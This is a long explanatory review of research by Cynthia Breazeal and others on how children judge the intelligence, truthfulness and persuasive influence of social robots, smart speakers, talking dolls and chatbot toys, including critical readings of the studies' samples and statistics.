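# Cynthia Breazeal's research on how children perceive and trust AI agents and voice assistants

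## Background, and the 2016 study of whether young children learn from robots

Cynthia Breazeal is a roboticist and a professor of media arts and sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT Media Lab's *Cynthia Breazeal*, she founded and directs the Personal Robots group at the Media Lab and co-founded Jibo, a company that made a social robot for consumers. She is the founding director of RAISE, an MIT initiative that teaches people of all ages about artificial intelligence. Between 2016 and 2019, she and various colleagues, including Stefania Druga, Randi Williams and Hae Won Park, ran a series of small studies on how children judge robots, smart speakers and talking toys. Breazeal is the first author of the 2016 paper but usually not of the later ones.

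How children perceive and trust AI agents became a practical question in the mid-2010s, when companies began selling speakers and dolls that answered children's spoken questions at home. Psychologists already had reason to doubt that young children would learn much from such devices. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recount in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* that children under 3 often fail to learn new words from a video, although they easily learn the same words from a person in the room. Unlike a video, a robot or talking doll can react to what a child does, and nobody knew how far that would lead children to treat it as they treat a person who tells them things.

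### Terms

In these papers, an agent is a device or program that responds to a child on its own, or seems to. Anthropomorphism means treating such a thing as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Young children do this readily, but they still distinguish robots from people in some ways. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, asked 94 Italian children aged 3 to 9 about the mental abilities of a person and of NAO, a small humanoid robot common in this research. Even the 3-year-olds credited the robot with less perception and knowledge than the person. But 3- and 5-year-olds gave the two similar scores for emotion and imagination, and only the older children distinguished between them on those abilities.

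Theory of mind is the ability to understand that others may know, want or believe different things. In the usual test, the child hears a story in which a character puts a ball in a box and leaves, and a sibling moves the ball to a basket. The experimenter asks where the first character will look for the ball. A child who does not yet understand that beliefs can be false names the basket, because that is where the ball is. Children typically begin to answer correctly around age 4. In the Italian sample, 32% of the 3-year-olds and 75% of the 5-year-olds passed at least one of two such tests. Breazeal's preschoolers were therefore at an age when many children are only starting to work out what others know, which is a large part of deciding whom to believe.

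Breazeal and her colleagues measured trust in different ways. In the 2017 play sessions, they asked children whether an agent tells the truth. In other work, they watched which agent a child chose to ask, or whose answer the child accepted. None of these methods measures whether the child likes the agent. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) distinguish social trust, such as a willingness to tell a robot a secret, from competency trust, which is confidence that the robot is capable or reliable. The 2016 study concerns competency trust.

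### Two robots and an unknown animal

In *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants* (2016), Breazeal, Paul Harris and colleagues tested whether preschoolers use a robot as an informant, meaning someone or something from which a child seeks and accepts information. Harris is a Harvard researcher who studies how children learn from what other people tell them. Earlier work had not settled the question. For example, toddlers had learned some words over two weeks from a robot called RUBI, but RUBI had a touch screen in its body, and the toddlers may have taken the robot for a display with a recorded voice.

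The team also wanted to know whether children would prefer a robot that showed contingent responsiveness, which means reacting at the right moment to what someone else says or does. People do this constantly in conversation, mostly with their eyes and posture, and infants who can't yet speak notice when it is missing.

Seventeen children took part, 8 girls and 9 boys, with a mean age of 4.2 years. All came from one Boston-area preschool that served mostly middle-class families. Each child met two DragonBots, one yellow and one green, which are medium-sized furry robots with a smartphone for a face. The phone's camera and microphone sent pictures and sound to a person elsewhere, who triggered the robot's speech, movements and facial expressions from a script. Researchers call this remote operation, or "Wizard of Oz" control, and the group used it again for the talking doll in 2018.

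The operator of the responsive robot turned it towards whoever was speaking and had it glance down at any object under discussion. For the other robot, the team took the actions that the responsive robot's operator had triggered in the previous child's session and replayed them at random times, so both robots moved about equally often. Both looked at the child while talking. When somebody else spoke, the responsive robot appeared to listen, while the other looked in random directions. The team varied which colour of robot was the responsive one.

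The child first chose a favourite from five familiar toy animals and told the robots about it. Each robot then introduced its own favourite, an exotic animal that it called by an invented name. The "loma" was white with big antlers and could go for weeks without water. The "mido" was black with curved horns and ate only leaves and grass. After a break for drawing, the experimenter asked the child to pick out each robot's favourite from a tray of three animals and to recall what the robot had said about it.

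For the main test, the experimenter then brought out another strange animal, admitted not knowing its name, and suggested asking Green or Yellow. After the child chose a robot, both robots answered regardless of the choice. One called the animal a "capy" and the other a "poba". The experimenter repeated both names and asked the child, "What do you think?" At the end, each child divided five stickers between the robots and rated how much he or she would like to play with each again.

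The children learned from both robots. They identified the responsive robot's favourite animal 88% of the time and the other robot's 94% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Most remembered at least one fact from each robot, but none recalled the animals' names. Breazeal and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much the children remembered from the two robots.

Most of the children, 14 of the 17 (82.4%), did choose to ask the responsive robot. Eleven (64.7%) then accepted its name for the animal, three (17.6%) accepted the other robot's, and the remaining three gave no answer or insisted on a name of their own. Over a session of about six minutes, the children looked at the responsive robot for an average of 97 seconds and at the other for 82. Nearly all of that gap arose while the experimenter was talking, which was also when the two robots behaved most differently.

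The children liked the two robots about equally. On average, they gave the responsive robot 2.38 stickers and the unresponsive one 2.44. Twelve children wanted to play again "a lot" with the responsive robot, and 14 with the unresponsive one.

The children seem to have preferred the responsive robot as a source of information but not as a playmate, and Breazeal and colleagues suggest that they did so without being aware of it. A parent or designer who asks a child which device is more fun may therefore learn little about which one the child will believe. Neither robot had shown that it was right about anything the children could check. The responsive one only appeared to pay attention, which is not evidence that it knew the names of animals.

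The result on asking is reasonably firm for a sample of 17 children. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur a little more than once in a hundred tries (p = .013). But the sample gives only a rough estimate of the size of the preference, since the true share among similar children could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 96%.

The result on acceptance is borderline, with a p-value of about .057, just above the customary threshold of .05. It rests on the 14 children who picked one of the two names. The p-value would have risen to about .18 if one of them had switched to the unresponsive robot, and dropped to about .013 if one had switched the other way. A child who has just chosen to ask Green may also accept Green's answer for consistency's sake, so acceptance is not fully separate evidence. The group writes more confidently on its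 MIT Media Lab project page, *Learning with Social Robots*, that "Children see socially contingent robots as more credible informants!"

The finding on liking is also limited, because most children gave both robots the top rating, which left little room for a preference to show. The study had so few children that it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Breazeal and colleagues suggest that technology often fails to teach young children because it seems alive without responding as a live partner would. Their data only partly support this, since the children preferred to consult the responsive robot but remembered just as much from the other one. Remote operation also limits the claim. A person did the listening, so the experiment tested how children react to human attentiveness in a robot's body, which commercial devices of the time could not offer.

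The small sample was typical of the field. Stower and colleagues pooled 20 experiments on children's trust in robots, including this one, and found a small average effect on competency trust (0.16 standard deviations). They calculated that a design in which every child meets both robots would need about 281 children per condition to detect it. The effect of gaze on asking looks much larger, either because responsiveness matters more than most of the things researchers have varied or because the small sample exaggerated it. In one of Stower and colleagues' statistical models, robots with more human-like behaviour earned less competency trust, contrary to the 2016 result. However, the overall effect of human-like features changed direction between models, so this finding is inconclusive.

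### When a robot and a person disagree

Later experimenters mostly varied their robots' accuracy rather than their gaze. Many used a version of the selective trust task, in which two speakers name familiar objects, one correctly and the other wrongly (calling a cup a ball, for instance), and then give conflicting names for an object the child has never seen. The name the child chooses shows whether the child considers past accuracy. Replacing one of the robots with a human shows whether accuracy matters more to the child than whether the speaker is a person.

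Before children have seen how accurate a partner is, they trust a robot about as much as an adult. Flanagan and colleagues had 168 children aged 4 to 7 play a word-guessing game online with a partner on video, either the robot NAO or a young woman. In each round, the partner suggested one of three made-up names and the child then chose one. In the first round, 62% of children with the robot and 61% of those with the woman chose the suggested name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the rest. After one mistake, most children still agreed with the partner. After two, agreement fell to between 25% and 43% in five of the six groups, roughly the rate expected from guessing, and to 7% in the sixth, where the human partner had gloated about giving the wrong answer.

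Children who believed that the robot knew the answers to many questions trusted it more. Believing that it could think for itself made no difference to their trust, so anthropomorphism does not by itself explain why a child trusts a machine.

Di Dio and colleagues likewise found no overall difference between robot and human partners. In their face-to-face game, the partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and then the child guessed. Children with better theory of mind followed either partner less, presumably because they realised that the partner couldn't see the doll either.

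Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, used a harder test, in which a robot and a person disagreed. A NAO robot first named familiar objects correctly while a person named them incorrectly, and then the two gave different names for unfamiliar objects. Canadian 5-year-olds sided with the robot. The 3-year-olds accepted the robot's and the person's names equally often, despite the person's earlier errors. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023), a University of Connecticut summary of the work, reports similar results with a truck-shaped robot, so the human shape of the NAO does not explain the older children's choice. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, report the same change between ages 3 and 5 with informants that did not speak.

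In 2024 Stower, Kappas and Sommer added the case in which the robot and the human are equally reliable. They showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a person naming objects, in which both were reliable, only the person was, or only the robot was. Children favoured whichever had been right before, and leaned towards the robot when both had been. The headline of Dolan's (2024) news report, *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, omits the condition that both had been right, though the text includes it. Children also tended to prefer the robot socially, and its mistakes did not necessarily change that. This agrees with the 2016 finding that how much children like a robot can differ from how much they believe it. However, the children only watched videos, and novelty may explain some of the robot's appeal.

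Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, gave each of 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 a single informant, human or robot, that named familiar things either correctly or incorrectly. Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate human. When the informant was inaccurate, the older children were equally wary of the human and the robot, while the younger ones (below about four and a half) were more willing to believe the human. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the team had asked the human to match her movements to the robot's, so livelier body language is unlikely to explain why the younger children trusted her more.

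The results of these experiments are fairly consistent on accuracy, but much less so on how age affects the choice between robot and human. In Singapore and Canada, the youngest children were less swayed towards the robot by the comparison than older ones were. Di Dio and colleagues found a similar shift, from favouring the human at 3 to favouring the robot at 7, after controlling for theory of mind. In the video study by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, however, younger children favoured the robot and older ones leaned more towards the human. These conflicting results could be due to differences in country, in whether the robot was physically present, or in whether the child had one informant or two.

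For older children, the kind of question also matters. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged 6 to 9 pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour. They described one robot as able to think and remember, another as able to feel emotions, and another as able to feel hunger and pain. The children trusted the thinking robot over the emotional one on factual matters, but showed no such preference when the task was to copy social behaviour.

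## How clever and truthful children think agents are: the 2017 play sessions and the 2018 maze study

Breazeal's group next turned from robots built for experiments to products that families could buy. In *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?*, Druga, Breazeal and colleagues (2017) asked 26 children aged 3 to 10 how clever, friendly and truthful they found four such products. A year later, Druga and others compared children's judgements of a robot with their parents' judgements. Both papers deal with attribution of intelligence, meaning how clever a child thinks an agent is, often compared with the child.

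### The 2017 play sessions

Two of the agents were smart speakers, a Google Home and an Amazon Echo Dot running the voice assistant Alexa. The others were Cozmo, a toy robot with wheels, a small lift and lit-up eyes, and Julie, a chatbot on a tablet that children could type or talk to. The team randomly divided 12 children aged 3 or 4 and 14 aged 6 to 10 into small groups within each age band. Each group played with one agent for 15 minutes, answered questions about it, and then did the same with a second agent. Four children lost focus and did not finish.

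The team turned the questionnaire into a game to hold the youngest children's attention. For each of ten items, two monsters each stated a belief about the agent, and the child put a sticker closer to the monster they agreed with. Children could therefore answer without reading, writing or putting their opinions into words.

Most of the children agreed that the agents were friendly and truthful. Almost 80% thought Alexa would always tell the truth, according to a New York Times essay by the writer Rachel Botsman, republished by Gulf News as *Co-parenting with Alexa the robot*. Since each child answered questions about only two of the four agents, that percentage is probably based on about a dozen children. It is also unclear whether a 4-year-old who says that Alexa tells the truth means that it doesn't lie or that its answers are correct.

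The children compared each agent's intelligence with their own. The paper gives percentages but not the number of children who rated each agent. Most of the percentages fit groups of five, and those for older children rating Google Home fit a group of seven. The table below uses these group sizes to convert the percentages into numbers of children. The older children's results cover only three agents. The missing one appears to be Julie, since the team collected only one session of data on it before the group became restless.

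| Age | Agent | Smarter than me | Neutral | Not as smart as me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | Alexa | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 3–4 | Google Home | none | all | none |
| 3–4 | Cozmo | 2 of 5 | none | 3 of 5 |
| 3–4 | Julie | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | none |
| 6–10 | Alexa | all | none | none |
| 6–10 | Google Home | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | none |
| 6–10 | Cozmo | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In their summary, Druga and colleagues say that younger children gave mixed answers while many older ones thought the agents smarter than themselves. That is clearly true only of Alexa. If between five and seven older children rated Alexa, then 9 to 11 of that age band's 17 to 19 ratings across all the agents put the agent above the child, which is little more than half. The age bands may also differ because the 3- and 4-year-olds had trouble getting the speakers and the chatbot to understand them, which would have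 given them little reason to think the agents clever.

Older children tended to explain an agent's cleverness by its access to information, and some tested how clever the agents were. Violet, a 7-year-old who knew a lot about sloths, asked both speakers about them. Google Home answered and Alexa didn't, so she judged Google Home "a little bit smarter". Mia, a 9-year-old, asked Google Home about things she already knew and concluded that it was probably as smart as she was. Experimenters use a similar test when they have a robot name familiar objects before unfamiliar ones. The girls' method is sensible, but it covers only facts a child already knows.

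The traits that made an agent seem clever differed from those that made it seem alive. Two boys said Cozmo had feelings because it could move its eyes "like a person", but only one of five older children thought Cozmo was smarter than them. Mia preferred Julie to Google Home because Julie seemed to have more feelings, and she described Google Home's manner as "I know everything".

The children also tried to find out what sort of thing an agent was. Younger ones asked Alexa its age and favourite colour, as they might ask a new acquaintance. Older ones asked whether an agent could open doors or had a phone inside it. The question in the paper's title came from a 6-year-old girl, who playfully tested the limits of several agents by asking them it. When one of the several Alexa speakers in the room failed to answer, a child suggested asking "the other Alexa", as though each speaker had its own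 knowledge. Children also repeated a question to the same device to see whether the answer would change. In MIT Technology Review's *Growing Up with Alexa* (2017), Breazeal says that children have long anthropomorphised technology, but that it is now happening a little differently.

The paper calls its findings preliminary, and the sessions were informal. Children played in groups and could hear one another's opinions. Parents were also in the room and helped children rephrase questions, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Stefania Druga on how kids can help teach us about AI* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk. Accounts differ on basic facts. Druga and Williams, in *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys*, describe 27 children aged 4 to 10 and six devices, including a talking dinosaur and a doll called My Friend Cayla.

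### A mouse and a robot in a maze

Alexa and a child are hard to compare because they do such different things. For their next study, *How smart are the smart toys?* (2018), Druga, Williams and colleagues chose a task that an animal, a robot and a child could all perform. They state the earlier result more strongly than before, writing that children aged 6 to 10 considered Alexa, Google Home, Cozmo and the Cayla doll more intelligent than themselves. The 2017 figures do not support this for Cozmo, and the 2017 paper has no figures for Cayla.

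The team recruited 30 children aged 4 to 10 and 23 parents from the Boston area, making 30 parent-child pairs because some of the children were siblings. Parents and children took part separately. Each watched six short videos in random order, three of a real mouse looking for cheese in a maze and three of Cozmo doing the same. In one video of each, the agent searched strategically, trying every option without repeating any. In another, it was lucky and went straight to the cheese. In the third, it turned at random and went down the same paths repeatedly before reaching the cheese. Participants rated the agent's intelligence from 1 to 5 after each video, and later said whether the mouse or the robot was smarter.

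They also drove Cozmo through a Lego maze themselves, seeing only its camera feed on a laptop. When the 4- and 5-year-olds struggled with the controls, a researcher drove and asked them for directions at every corner. The researchers hoped that experiencing the maze from Cozmo's position would refine people's ideas about how the robot worked.

Most children (p = .013) and most parents (p = .017) called the robot smarter than the mouse, although the researchers had designed the videos to make the two agents equal. About half of the participants said that both agents were smarter than themselves, and nobody said that only the mouse was. One 7-year-old explained that "robots are already smart", which suggests that some children had formed this judgement before the study.

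Luck had opposite effects on participants' ratings of the two agents. They rated the lucky mouse highest of the three mice, apparently because it was fast. They rated the lucky robot lowest of the three robots because they thought a robot that made no mistakes must have received the answer in advance, a suspicion they did not have about the mouse. For both agents, the strategic and random versions got similar ratings, even though the random one kept repeating its mistakes. Participants therefore paid little attention to the quality of the search.

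Programming also puzzled them. A 9-year-old chose the mouse because it was an animal, whereas humans had programmed the robot. One mother chose the robot because the human controlling it might be smarter than a mouse. Younger children sometimes explained the robot as they would an animal. A 5-year-old decided Cozmo was too little to have a brain and must find its way with its eyes.

Driving the robot seems to have had little effect on how participants saw it. Half of them drove it before giving their ratings and half after, and the order made no difference to their answers. Druga likewise said in her talk, as paraphrased by Joho the Blog, that children who got the robot through the maze did not change their view of how smart it was. Druga and colleagues write that participants' perspectives changed after driving, but the remarks they quote are about how hard the maze was.

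### Do parents shape these views?

In 21 of the 30 pairs, parent and child chose the same agent as smarter, and ten pairs explained their reasoning in very similar language. The 21 matches are weak evidence of influence, because most people in both generations chose the robot. The p-values suggest that roughly three-quarters of each group did so. At that rate, about 19 of 30 children would agree with a randomly chosen adult.

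The team's main evidence is how far each child's six ratings were from their parent's. Across all ages, children's ratings were not significantly closer to their own parents' than to other participants'. But the 8- to 10-year-olds' ratings were closer to their parents' than the younger children's were to theirs (p = .024), and closer than the ratings of participants who were not parent and child were to each other (p = .028). Druga and colleagues infer that by the time children are eight, their parents heavily influence how they perceive an agent's intelligence.

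The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The older group had only about ten children. The paper's list of participants gives ten, but its percentages for what children talked about fit eleven. If the two p-values are uncorrected, neither would stay below .05 after a standard correction for three comparisons.

A more basic problem is that 8- to 10-year-olds may judge robots more like adults do. The group of unrelated participants does not rule this out, because it includes both children and adults. A 9-year-old who rates the robot as most adults do would be close to both their own mother and other children's mothers. To separate the two explanations, the team would need to compare each older child's ratings with those of their own parent and those of other children's parents. Only a closer match with the child's own parent would point to the family.

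The reasons participants gave do not support the case for influence either. When they described the robot, 91% of the older children mentioned its strategy, compared with 30% of parents and 26% of younger children. None of the older children mentioned its mental abilities, such as remembering, but 35% of parents and 37% of younger children did. On both points, the younger children were closer to the parents than the older children were. Influence is still plausible, since families share devices and talk about them, but this study cannot show how strong it is.

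### Voice assistants at home

Later researchers gave children more than 15 minutes with the technology. Lovato, Piper and Wartella's 2019 paper *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?* reported on 18 American families who had never owned a smart speaker. Each had a child aged 5 or 6 and kept a Google Home Mini for about two weeks. The device fully answered only half of the children's questions and declined to answer another 22%. Even so, 15 of the 18 children called it trustworthy at the end. Nine said it was smarter than they were, and seven said it was not.

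The children's reasons resembled those from 2017. Those who thought the speaker smarter often said it knew more facts, while several who thought themselves smarter said they were better at solving problems. When asked how the speaker found its answers, one boy guessed that "she looks things up on her phone". The speaker failed frequently over the two weeks, but this evidently did not persuade most of the children that it was unreliable, perhaps because a refusal to answer does not look like a mistake. A 5-year-old also cannot easily check what it says about animals or distant places.

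Children may call a device trustworthy without believing it over a person. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, let 30 children aged 5 and 6 choose between asking an Amazon Echo and asking a woman in the room. On each of three trials, the experimenter showed the child a picture of an obscure animal, such as a tarsier, and the child chose which of the two to ask where it came from. The Echo and the woman then gave conflicting answers. Children chose to ask the Echo about seven times in ten, by the statistical model's estimate, but showed no reliable preference for its answers. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that children ask the device because it is new and fun to do so. They add that some children may have felt obliged to side with a person who was present.

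In the largest of these surveys, *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) collected questionnaires from 166 pupils aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish schools in fairly affluent areas and held group interviews with 28 children aged 6 and over. Nearly all the questionnaire respondents (92%) had a smart speaker at home. Most (79%) called Alexa smart, but only 35% said that it always gives correct information, while 44% answered "maybe" and 21% "no". The 11-year-olds were the most likely to call it smart, even though they realised that it was sometimes wrong.

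The Scottish children were much more sceptical than the children who judged Alexa's truthfulness in 2017. They were older on average, most had lived with the device, and they were asked about correctness, which is harder to claim for any source than honesty. The results agree better on intelligence, as children in both studies associated being smart with having a lot of facts. In the interviews, children generally considered smart speakers more intelligent than themselves but less intelligent than scientists.

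Andries and Robertson also asked children how much they trusted their speaker compared with a friend. Overall, 62% trusted it less, 28% the same and 9% more. Among the 8-year-olds, however, 49% trusted it as much as a friend and 13% more. The researchers asked this in a set of questions about privacy and secrets, so it measures something closer to social trust than to confidence in the speaker's answers.

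### Chatbots and toys built on language models

The speaker in the 2019 study could not use its previous answer to interpret a follow-up question. Large language models can sustain a conversation, which gives children more reason to think the machine has a mind. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 American children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child told one story with Fluffo, one with a parent, and one with both. A researcher checked everything the chatbot produced before the child heard it.

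The children then answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, and each kind of ability was scored out of 5. Fluffo averaged 4.4 for knowing and learning, 4.0 for perceiving, 3.7 for imagination and 3.6 for emotion. Parents averaged between 4.57 and 4.95 on all four. The children therefore rated the chatbot nearly as capable of knowing and learning as a parent, but somewhat less capable of feeling. The team did not ask whether they would believe Fluffo's answers.

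The study also used light sensors in a cap to measure blood flow in the front of the brain, and got usable data from 18 children. Those who thought Fluffo could see and hear had more activity in a region involved in thinking about other minds when they were alone with it (r = .68), and less when a parent joined in (r = −.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent's presence may spare the child some of the work of interpreting the chatbot. But the session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was already familiar. The team also measured each session against the average of all three, so a high value in one tends to lower the others, and the two correlations are not separate evidence. The experiment addresses how a parent's presence affects a child in the moment, but the maze paper's proposal that parents pass on their opinions of AI is still untested.

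Children still try to find out how clever such a system is when it is inside a soft toy. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 over two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025. The children played in small groups with three plush toys from Curio, called Grem, Grok and Gabbo, which use a language model to hold open-ended conversations. They also completed comic strips about what might happen next with such a toy. The researchers analysed about four and a half hours of video and the toys' conversation logs.

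As in 2017, the children began with questions they would ask a new acquaintance, about names, birthdays and favourite colours. Then they quizzed the toys. Violet had tested the speakers on a subject she knew, but two of these boys posed harder and harder sums, ending with one that included an invented number. One of them cheered when the toy didn't understand. The other said "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Dangol told the University of Washington that seeing signs of intelligence in a plush toy both interested and disturbed the children.

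The children also tested the toys' social understanding by teasing them. One boy told his toy that he was in college and it was in pre-K, and the toy cheerfully went along with this. Other children called the toys ugly or dumb and got friendly replies or apologies. One asked a toy whether it was evil, and when it said no, he asked whether an evil person would say the same. Dangol and colleagues interpret the teasing as another intelligence test, which the toys failed because they did not recognise mockery.

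The study cannot show how common such doubts are, because it involved eight children who already knew the researchers and who played with one company's products while adults watched. It also has no ratings to compare with those from 2017. It does show that these children looked for a toy's limits even when it conversed fluently, and that they expected a clever toy to understand a joke as well as a sum.

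## Whether a talking doll can change a child's judgement: "My doll says it's OK" (2018)

A child who calls a talking toy truthful may still ignore what it says, so the group ran a separate experiment to test whether a toy could change children's answers and behaviour. *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) compared a doll's influence with an adult's, using five questions about right and wrong and a box that children were not supposed to open. The conference published the paper as work in progress.

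### The questions and the box

The doll was My Friend Cayla, which looks and sounds like a toddler. It cannot see or move, and it normally uses a phone app to tell stories and play games. The team preferred it to a research robot because it would look familiar to children. During the experiment, a researcher spoke for Cayla remotely by sending audio from a phone to the doll's speaker.

Forty children aged 4 to 10 took part. Twelve had the doll as a partner, 14 had an adult, and a control group of 14 had no partner. A child would have been a fairer human counterpart to Cayla, but the researchers thought it unethical to train one for the role.

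Each child first watched five short videos alone on a tablet and was asked whether the act in each one was "OK or not OK". Two of the acts, teasing and hitting another child, were moral transgressions, which hurt someone. The other three were socio-conventional transgressions, which break only a local rule: taking out a toy during snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare.

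The child then played tic-tac-toe with the partner. The adult had instructions to be silly and to lose at least half the games. After the game, the child heard the partner call each act "OK" before answering the same five questions again. The partner did not argue if the child disagreed. Children in the control group simply answered twice.

The researchers measured conformity by counting the times children changed their answer from "not OK" to "OK" after hearing someone else's. They left out any question a child had answered "OK" the first time, which removed 14% of the answers.

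Thirty-one of the children went on to the second task. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat in it, asked them to wait without looking inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. The partner prompted the child to look once a minute. In the first prompt, the partner only mentioned that there was a surprise in the box. In the fourth, the partner suggested that looking would be OK, and in the fifth, told the child to look.

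### What the children did

Across all three groups, children changed 25% of the answers that counted. They changed 31% of their answers to conventional questions and 15% of their answers to moral ones. Williams and colleagues compared each partner's group with the control group, using a test that ranks children by the share of answers they changed. The medians below appear to be for the group with the partner.

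| Questions | With the adult: median share changed | Adult against control | With the doll: median share changed | Doll against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 40% | p = .004 | 20% | p = .048 |
| Three conventional | 67% | p = .012 | 33% | p = .142 |
| Two moral | 0% | p = .208 | 0% | p = .033 |

The adult's results followed the pattern the researchers expected. Earlier work with preschoolers had found that children yield to other children on both moral and conventional questions, but more on conventional ones, where the right answer depends on local custom. Adults can show the same tendency. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a German experiment in which 97 students conformed more on social norms than on moral ones. The doll's results were surprising because they differed reliably from the control group's on the moral questions but not on the conventional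 ones.

Cayla had almost no success in getting children to open the box early. Eight of the 31 children did so, including six of the 12 with the adult. Children waited an average of 4 minutes 53 seconds in the control group, 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult and 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll. Almost half of the children with the adult admitted by the end that they wanted to look, compared with only one child with the doll.

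### Testing the doll, or correcting it

Williams and colleagues suggest that some children went along with Cayla to see what it would do. One child, whom they call Jamie, stared at the doll when it approved of teasing and chose "not OK", but chose "OK" on the next three questions. People may also feel freer to break a norm in front of a robot because it will not judge them.

However, Jamie's behaviour illustrates the moral result poorly. Teasing was one of only two moral questions, and Jamie did not give way on it. At least two of the three later "OK" answers must therefore have been about conventional rules, on which the doll had no reliable effect.

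The second explanation is that children treated Cayla as a younger child who had not yet learned how to behave. When the doll suggested looking in the box, a boy called Casey said it was "being very naughty" and moved the box further away. This explanation fits the failure of the second task well. It could also explain why children might not accept what Cayla said about daycare rules, but a toddler who doesn't know when to sit down seems an equally poor guide to whether hitting is acceptable.

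After the tasks, children in the doll group rated Cayla on seven-point scales. Their ratings of its intelligence covered nearly the whole range. Of the 11 children who rated its truthfulness, two said it always told the truth and five chose the midpoint. These children were less trusting than those in the 2017 study, but they had just heard the doll approve of hitting.

The children's ratings did not correlate with how often they had conformed. One boy, Avery, never adopted Cayla's answers and often scolded it, yet said afterwards that it always told the truth because "she is a very nice doll". Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should observe what children do as well as ask them what they think. The missing correlation is weak support for this sensible advice, because with 11 children a correlation would need to exceed about .6 to be statistically significant. The children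 also gave their ratings last, so the ratings cannot show whether those who trusted the doll beforehand were easier to influence.

### Does the moral finding hold up?

Williams and colleagues conclude that the doll could directly influence children's moral judgements. They make the claim more prominent in the title on the MIT Media Lab's website, which has the subtitle "Voice-Enabled Toy Influences Children's Moral Decisions". In *Growing up with AI* (2018), a master's thesis that Breazeal supervised, Druga writes that young people "sometimes even defer" to agents when making decisions. The magazine Nautilus repeated the moral finding while arguing that it may be negligent to leave children alone with an AI.

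The result on the moral questions depends on at most five children, each of whom had one or two answers to change. A median of zero among 12 children means that at least seven changed neither moral answer. On the conventional questions, the median child with the doll changed an answer, but the doll's effect was not statistically significant, partly because children in the control group also changed some of those answers.

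The researchers also ran six comparisons with the control group, and each one increased the likelihood of getting a p-value below .05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about .008. Only the adult's overall effect (p = .004) meets that threshold, so the doll's moral and overall results are not significant after the correction.

For the doll's overall effect, the paper reports a test statistic (U) of 25 and a p-value of .048, but with groups of 12 and 14, that statistic would give a p-value of about .002. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the test left out several children. If the statistic is right and the p-value is wrong, the evidence for the doll's overall influence is stronger than the reported p-value suggests, but this would not strengthen the separate claim about moral questions.

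Williams and colleagues infer that conformity may work differently with a smart toy than with a person, but they never compared the doll with the adult directly. On the moral questions, the doll's group differed significantly from the control group (p = .033) and the adult's group did not (p = .208), but two partners with the same influence can easily produce those p-values. The partners also differed in age, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of seeming to be two years old. Casey might have scolded a real toddler who wanted to open the box, and an adult who says "look inside" has some authority to cancel another adult's instruction.

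Another difficulty is that the control group had neither a game nor a companion. Some children may have answered more playfully the second time because they had just been playing with a doll, whatever the doll said. A group that heard Cayla answer "not OK", or say nothing, would have tested this. The researchers also did not ask the questions again after Cayla had gone, which might have helped show whether the children believed what they had said. Children sometimes repeat an opinion aloud without believing it. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment in which children sided with a group of adults who had picked the wrong line as the longest, but trusted what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

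The doll's failure with the box is just as uncertain. Only eight of the 12 children in the doll group heard its prompts. The other four did not do this task, and the paper gives no reason. Even if none of the eight had opened the box early, the true share of similar children who would do so could plausibly be as high as 37%.

### Three robots and a line

Two months after the doll paper, a European team published a larger experiment, using a task with a clearer right answer. It used a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant sits with several people and says which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The task is easy, but the others are working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all give the same wrong answer before the participant speaks. The students Asch tested gave the group's wrong answer on 32% of those trials, although a quarter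 of them never did.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the group with three NAO robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. The robots looked at the screen, named a line and occasionally glanced at the participant. Sixty adults did the task, 20 alone, 20 with three people and 20 with the three robots. The three people made participants much less accurate on the critical trials, but the robots had no detectable effect (p = .48).

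The team then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots did worse on the critical trials (p = .002) but no worse on the others, so the robots were not just distracting them. University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions* gives the scores as 87% for children tested alone and 75% for those with the robots. Of the wrong answers children gave on critical trials with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answer.

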